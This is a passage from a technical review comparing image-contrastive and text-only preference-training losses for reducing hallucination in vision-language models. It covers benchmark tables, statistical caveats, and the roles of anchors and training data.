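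The sofa test suggested earlier for S-VCO is useful for any of these losses. If training has made "There is a sofa" less probable only under the edited copy, the model has learned to assign lower probability to statements when the image has been edited.

These tests use answers that somebody else wrote, and a model may score such answers well without ever producing them. The developer should therefore also ask the model the question with each image of a pair and count how often it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the image cannot get both right.

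Another check is to repeat the training without images, as Wang and colleagues did for text DPO. In mDPO, removing the images makes the inputs on both sides of the image-contrast term identical, so its margin is always zero and it has no effect on the weights. Only text DPO and the anchor remain, both computed on text alone. If the full run does no better than this one, the images have contributed nothing measurable. The extra run takes less compute than the full run because it has no image tokens.

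*PerPO* (2025) similarly compares results with and without image input for its own method, which ranks more than two answers at once. It reports significant gains over DPO with image input and concludes that its training relies more on the image. The gains support that conclusion only if they are smaller without the image, since a method that is better in general would be ahead in both cases.

The test questions must also require the image. ScienceQA is a poor choice because Wu and colleagues found that the base model lost only about 4% of its score when they removed the images.

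### Choosing a checkpoint

The held-out pairs can also be used to decide when to stop training. Wu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 31 steps, which gives about 22 checkpoints in an MVC run, and reported the one with the best average on the benchmarks themselves. If the 22 averages differed only by independent noise, the best would lie about 1.9 standard errors above the mean. The real inflation is probably smaller because neighboring checkpoints are similar. Choosing the checkpoint on held-out pairs and running the benchmarks once would avoid it.

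## What the comparisons have measured

One way to measure what an image contrast adds is to train the same model twice on the same data, once with text DPO and once with the extra terms. The mDPO paper reported the first such results in 2024, and at least three other groups have since compared mDPO with text DPO. The results agree only in part. None of these three re-runs includes text DPO with an anchor but no image contrast, so they measure the effect of mDPO as a whole rather than that of the image contrast alone.

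### The results of 2024

Wang and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 pairs from the Silkie data.

| Model and training | Object HalBench responses with an invented object (%) | MMHalBench score | AMBER hallucination rate (%) | AMBER object coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B, untrained | 43.0 | 2.11 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Text DPO | 44.3 | 2.28 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| mDPO | 27.0 | 2.96 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
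| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, untrained | 54.7 | 2.19 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| Text DPO | 49.0 | 2.14 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| mDPO | 35.7 | 2.39 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

On Bunny, text DPO did not improve the Object HalBench result, while mDPO lowered the share of responses with an invented object to 27.0%. With 300 responses, mDPO's lead over text DPO is about 4.5 standard errors on Bunny and 3.3 on LLaVA, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. Each figure comes from one training run, so the standard errors don't include variation between runs. On MMHalBench, mDPO's lead on LLaVA is 0.25 points, which is too small to be much evidence of a difference.

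Domain experts also compared Bunny's answers to the MMHalBench questions after training with mDPO and with text DPO. They judged the mDPO answer better or equally good in 89% of cases. This comparison is useful because the benchmark's usual judge never receives the image.

Training on more data improved MMHalBench results for mDPO but not for text DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that the objective can matter more than the scale and diversity of the data. They point out that Bunny scored 2.96 on MMHalBench after mDPO on 10,000 pairs, close to the 3.01 that Qwen-VL-Chat, a stronger 7B model, scored after text DPO on 80,000. But Qwen-VL-Chat already scored 2.89 before that training, so the similar scores only weakly support their conclusion.

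### What other groups found

| Run by | Model | Training data | Measure | Text DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Silkie | Average gain over the untrained model (%) | 0.82 | 2.34 |
| | | MVC | Same | 7.54 | 1.43 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | Silkie | Same | −0.11 | 1.88 |
| | | MVC | Same | 4.70 | 4.67 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Their own | AMBER accuracy (%) | 71.3 | 80.6 |
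| | | | Object HalBench responses with an invented object (%) | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Their own | AMBER accuracy (%) | 69.2 | 83.8 |
| | | | Object HalBench responses with an invented object (%) | 15.4 | 20.9 |
| *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | Synthetic pairs | Average of five benchmarks | 60.32 | 61.64 |
| | | Edited pairs | Same | 60.40 | 62.02 |
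| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Synthetic pairs | Same | 64.97 | 65.70 |
| | | Edited pairs | Same | 66.08 | 66.24 |

mDPO is ahead in eight of the twelve rows. The closest thing to a replication is the first row, where Wu and colleagues used the Silkie data and one of the original base models. Their MMHalBench scores were 2.06 for text DPO and 2.39 for mDPO, very near the original 2.14 and 2.39. With its original data, then, mDPO's advantage over text DPO holds up in other hands.

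The advantage disappears with MVC, the filtered pairs that differ in one visible detail. mDPO's poor result on LLaVA-1.5 deserves little weight because mDPO was trained at a lower learning rate. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the learning rates were equal and the two methods tied.

S-VCO gained more than either on the same data, averaging 12.17% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 8.59% on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. The 12.17% is less impressive than it looks, because it is a mean of nine percentage improvements and 43% of it comes from two MMHalBench figures based on the same 96 questions. Better evidence for S-VCO is that it beat text DPO on 17 of the 18 individual results for the two models.

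### A large gain and a loss in one re-run

The biggest lead in the table is mDPO's on AMBER's yes/no questions in the tests by Liu and colleagues, 9.3 points for the 7B model and 14.6 for the 13B model. Part of it may come from the form of the answers. If a scorer reads every answer as either yes or no, and the accuracy is $a$, then F1 cannot exceed

$$\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

If every answer were yes or no, the 13B model's accuracy of 69.2% after text DPO would limit its F1 score to 81.8%, but its F1 score in the same row is 84.6%. This may be because the scorer could not read some answers as yes or no, which would lower accuracy more than F1. The 7B model's F1 score of 82.6% is just below its limit of 83.2%. If all its answers were yes or no, about 96% of the correct ones would have to be the same word.

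Text DPO seems to have disrupted how these models answer yes/no questions, and mDPO avoided that. This is an advantage, but it doesn't necessarily mean that mDPO's models recognize more of what is in an image. mDPO's lead in F1 is only about 4 points at both model sizes.

On Object HalBench, the same mDPO models did worse than text DPO. The gap at 7B, 19.9% against 12.9%, is a little over two standard errors, and mDPO was also worse at 13B. Liu and colleagues blame errors in the captions from which their pipeline generated the answers. Text DPO trained on the same answers, so caption errors alone don't explain the gap. They may affect mDPO more because both of its added terms use only the correct answer, and the anchor raises the probability of that whole answer, including its mistakes.

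Another possibility is that descriptions mention fewer objects after text DPO. The two 7B models were much closer in the share of mentioned objects that were invented, at 8.8% after text DPO and 10.1% after mDPO. Object coverage would help test this, but the paper doesn't report it.

### The anchor may explain much of mDPO's lead

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* has the widest comparison, with six methods. On LLaVA-OneVision with edited pairs, every method scored between 66.08 (text DPO) and 66.82 (IC-VCO). IC-VCO's 0.48-point lead over the runner-up, S-VCO, comes entirely from R-Bench, which tests how well models handle damaged images. The two methods are level on the other four benchmarks combined, and IC-VCO has the lowest HallusionBench scores of the six.

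The differences are larger on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. With both datasets, each of the three methods with an anchor (mDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO) scored higher than all three published without one (text DPO, V-DPO and S-VCO). SymMPO's averages are within 0.15 points of mDPO's, although SymMPO never compares one answer across two images. mDPO's lead on this model is therefore more likely to come from the anchor than from the image contrast.

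S-VCO gives a rough idea of what image comparisons can do without an anchor. Over the two models and two datasets, it scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than text DPO. (It also leaves out text DPO's own loss, so it might have gained more with both.)

### Better answers can do as much as a better loss

Changing the training data affected the results of text DPO more than any change of loss did. After text DPO on Silkie, 49.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses on Object HalBench mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 12.9% after text DPO on the data of Liu and colleagues. The two groups' scores for the model before DPO were only about 2 points apart, so differences in testing can't account for much of the gap.

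A comparison with TPO, an earlier method without an image contrast, supports the same point. Liu and colleagues took their 21,400 images and questions from TPO's dataset and wrote new answers, so the published TPO model and their SymMPO model learned from the same images. Both models hallucinated on 42.7% of the MMHalBench questions, and their AMBER F1 scores were close, at 87.2% for TPO and 87.7% for SymMPO. On Object HalBench, TPO invented an object in 5.0% of responses, against 19.5% for SymMPO. SymMPO did better on HallusionBench (44.3% against 41.6%). The training settings may also differ, but training on TPO's answers alone was enough to achieve most of SymMPO's performance.

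The strongest recent case for working on the answers comes from Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*. Their method, ViPSy, uses several images per example, but only to prepare the data:

1. The model that is to be trained writes several captions of a photograph.
2. An image generator draws a new picture from each caption.
3. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each drawing with the photograph and notes which objects appear in both. It then merges these notes into one list.
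4. The first model describes the photograph eight times with the help of this list.
5. The larger model picks the description that fits the photograph best and the one that fits it worst.

Training is then ordinary text DPO on the two descriptions, with the photograph but without the list. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ViPSy reduced the share of Object HalBench responses containing an invented object from 51.3% to 4.0%. OPA-DPO, the method with partly masked rejected images, had 8.6% in the same comparison. ViPSy also scored higher on CV-Bench, a test of basic visual skills (64.4% against 59.5%).

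In Nam and Jeong's ablation, training a model on its own descriptions reduced hallucination more than training it on descriptions by a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They averaged five hallucination figures from Object HalBench and AMBER. The full method, in which the model writes its own descriptions with the list, lowered this average from 25.2 to 3.7. The average was 7.1 when the model wrote the descriptions without the list, and 11.2 when Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote them with the list.

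These results don't show that an image contrast is useless. OPA-DPO and ViPSy differ in their data as well as their losses, and Nam and Jeong did not try an image-contrast term on ViPSy's pairs or include mDPO, S-VCO or SymMPO in their comparison. But a developer who still trains on answers from another source can probably gain more by replacing those answers than by adding a loss term.

### Fewer inventions or fewer mentions

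Bunny's lower hallucination rate after mDPO could come partly from mentioning fewer objects. It covered 67.4% of the annotated objects with mDPO, compared with 74.1% with text DPO. Wang and colleagues call this decrease minor compared with the drop in hallucination.

A rough calculation supports them, assuming that every object the model mentions is equally likely to be invented. After text DPO, that chance is 7.9%, according to AMBER's CHAIR metric, and a hallucination rate of 58.9% then implies about eleven mentions per description. Removing a random 9% of the mentions would lower the rate to about 55%, but mDPO lowered it to 37.7%. By the same calculation, the model dropped nearly half of its invented objects and only about a tenth of its real ones.

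A model could do this without relying more on the image, by leaving out the easily imagined objects that AMBER's Cog figure counts. On Bunny, this figure fell from 4.8% with text DPO to 2.4% with mDPO. On LLaVA, it was 2.3% with text DPO and 2.4% with mDPO, although invented objects overall fell from 6.5% to 4.4% of mentions. The image contrast therefore did not further reduce LLaVA's guesses based on what the scene suggests, which are the ones it should prevent most.

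LLaVA's coverage also fell less, from 55.1% to 52.4%, still slightly above the untrained model's 51.8%. The losses with CHiP and OPA-DPO, described earlier, were similar, at around three to five points. The trade-off is unknown for the symmetric methods because the SymMPO and IC-VCO papers use only AMBER's yes/no questions, which have no coverage figure, and Wu and colleagues did not use AMBER.

### Questions with a false premise

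Some MMHalBench questions assume something untrue about the picture, like the earlier one about the rider of a parked motorcycle. On these questions, Bunny's mean score was 0.83 out of 6 before training, 1.50 after text DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. The gap between the two methods here accounts for about half of mDPO's overall lead on the benchmark.

The difference between 1.50 and 4.17 is also based on only about 12 questions, and it is two to three standard errors if the marks have a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points. In the other seven categories, the average rose from 2.39 to 2.79. Bunny did slightly worse than it did with text DPO on questions about attributes (3.08 against 3.25) and surroundings (4.08 against 4.25). The untrained model scored 3.92 on attributes, higher than both.

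A model can do well on questions with false premises by learning to contradict the question. To rule this out, each of these questions would need to be paired with one whose premise is true. HallusionBench's 455 control pairs come close to this design. Under the benchmark's strictest score, a model gets credit only if it is right about every version of an image.

| Model and data | Untrained | Text DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
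|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.95 | 7.25 | 6.81 | 7.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.59 | 10.32 | 9.23 | 10.54 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic pairs | 25.90 | 27.93 | 31.43 | 31.23 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited pairs | 25.90 | 30.11 | 30.99 | 31.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic pairs | 24.95 | 31.67 | 36.94 | 36.50 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, edited pairs | 24.95 | 37.88 | 37.45 | 37.67 |

The first two rows come from Liu and colleagues and the others from *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. On LLaVA-1.5, mDPO got slightly fewer pairs right than text DPO at both sizes, by two and five pairs out of 455. At 7B, SymMPO's accuracy on individual questions was 4.1 points higher than text DPO's, but it still got no more complete pairs right. All these models fail more than 89% of the pairs, so the test may be too hard to show a difference between them.

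On the two newer models, mDPO gained 3.5 and 5.3 points over text DPO with synthetic pairs, but almost nothing with edited pairs. The standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so the pattern is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because answers that differ only in an edited detail already make text DPO use the image.

### Gains on tests that need the image

If a method improves visual grounding, its gains should be largest where the image matters most. S-VCO's gains follow this pattern, and Wu and colleagues found that they grow more steeply with a benchmark's dependence on the image than those of any other method they compared.

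However, the gains of text DPO and mDPO also grow with it, and more so after training on MVC than on Silkie. Text DPO has no image contrast, so the trend alone is not evidence of image contrast.

The marking is a further problem, since GPT-4 marks the three most image-dependent benchmarks. Without these three, the average gain on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave shrinks from 8.6% to 2.7% for S-VCO, from 4.7% to 1.3% for text DPO on MVC, and from 4.7% to 1.4% for mDPO. S-VCO's gain is still about twice that of the other two on the remaining five benchmarks, which have fixed answers. Most of the reported gain therefore depends on GPT-4's marks, but a change in style would not easily explain the rest.

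### Side effects on other abilities

The training mostly preserves general ability. In tests by Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 33.3% on MMStar before training, 33.4% after text DPO and 34.2% after mDPO.

Training with mDPO can lower accuracy on some benchmarks while raising it on others. When Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with mDPO on the Silkie data, its accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, fell from 46.4% to 41.7%, while text DPO raised it to 49.2%. Accuracy on CV-Bench fell from 59.3% to 53.2% with mDPO and to 57.0% with text DPO. The same mDPO run raised accuracy on RealworldQA from 35.3% to 44.2%. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, mDPO lowered neither the TextVQA nor the CV-Bench score, and both were within a quarter of a point of text DPO's.

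Questions about relations between objects show a more consistent loss. In all four settings of *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, mDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO scored lower than text DPO on AMBER's relation questions, with mDPO between 1.6 and 8.1 points lower. S-VCO and V-DPO were never more than 2 points below text DPO. The methods that scored lower in every setting are again the ones that use anchors, and removing the anchors from IC-VCO raised its relation score from 70.5% to 73.6%. Anchors help on questions about existence and attributes, so this loss does not show in the averages.

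### Robustness to damaged images

Training against cropped and noisy images makes a correct answer less probable when the picture is poor, and many photographs are poor. The lost probability may go to a wrong answer.

R-Bench is the only benchmark in these comparisons that tests for this. The paper reports its scores in two columns, "Dis" and "Ref", without defining them. They presumably stand for distorted images and the undistorted references. Each cell below gives the "Dis" score first.

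| Model and data | Untrained | Text DPO | mDPO | S-VCO | IC-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic pairs | 56.0 / 59.1 | 59.0 / 63.2 | 60.4 / 63.8 | 59.8 / 63.4 | 59.7 / 63.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited pairs | 56.0 / 59.1 | 57.6 / 61.3 | 60.0 / 65.8 | 59.0 / 63.4 | 60.7 / 64.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic pairs | 66.2 / 72.0 | 63.2 / 69.0 | 63.0 / 70.3 | 63.4 / 69.6 | 65.3 / 71.1 |
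| LLaVA-OneVision, edited pairs | 66.2 / 72.0 | 64.1 / 68.4 | 64.5 / 70.1 | 64.3 / 69.7 | 66.7 / 72.1 |

On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave every method improved both scores. On LLaVA-OneVision nearly every method lowered both, including text DPO, so the image contrast is not the obvious culprit. All methods began with the same supervised fine-tuning, which may have done the damage. The table has no row for the fine-tuned model before preference training, so there is no way to check. (For the same reason, no gain over the untrained model in this paper belongs to preference training alone.)

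mDPO did better than text DPO on distorted images in three of the four settings and 0.2 points worse in the other, which is mildly reassuring. The spacing of the scores suggests about 495 questions per column, so each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

But these runs barely test the worry about poor photographs. S-VCO and IC-VCO were trained here on complete pictures, either synthetic or edited, and the paper does not make clear whether its mDPO run used those pictures or mDPO's usual crops. The comparison also leaves out methods that add heavy noise, such as MFPO and CHiP. A developer who trains against noisy images should test the model on noisy images before relying on it.

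### How far to trust the rankings

Every new method outperforms its rivals in the paper that introduces it. SymMPO beat mDPO on all ten metrics at both model sizes in its own paper. When *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* compared the two methods, SymMPO had the higher average in two of four settings, and the averages were never more than 0.2 points apart. S-VCO gained nearly twice as much as mDPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave in its own paper, but in the later comparison it scored lower than mDPO on that model with both datasets.

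The later comparison is also uneven. Its "SymMPO" omits the original's text DPO term, which needs extra wrong answers. The baselines also kept their published settings, while IC-VCO had its own weights. This is common practice and no sign of bad faith, but it means that leads of half a point should not count as evidence that one method is better.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. The OPA-DPO paper reports an invented object in 13.0% of its 7B model's responses on Object HalBench. Liu and colleagues tested the released model and found 6.1%, while Nam and Jeong reported 8.6%. Differences in how the groups ran the benchmark can evidently halve the measured hallucination rate, a larger reduction than most training losses in this field achieve.

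The papers on mDPO, SymMPO, S-VCO and IC-VCO report neither repeated runs nor error bars. Nam and Jeong repeated one of their experiments five times and found that scores varied less between runs when the model wrote more candidate descriptions per image. So the same training method can produce noticeably different models, and one run per method isn't enough to show whether a small improvement is due to the method or to chance.

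The re-runs are also limited by their base models, none of which is newer than LLaVA-OneVision, from 2024. The choice of base model could matter a lot. ViPSy cut the average hallucination figure by 85% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but by only 14% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 12% on mPLUG-Owl3-7B, 22% on InternVL3.5-8B and 25% on Kimi-VL-A3B. These newer models hallucinate much less to begin with, averaging between 6.7 and 11.5 before training, against 25.2 for LLaVA-1.5.

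ViPSy does not use image contrast, and the ViPSy paper's only comparison on the newer models is with the same models before training. The best available hint about image-contrastive training is MISP-DPO's small gain over text DPO on the Qwen2.5-VL models, described earlier, and that result comes from the paper that introduced MISP-DPO.
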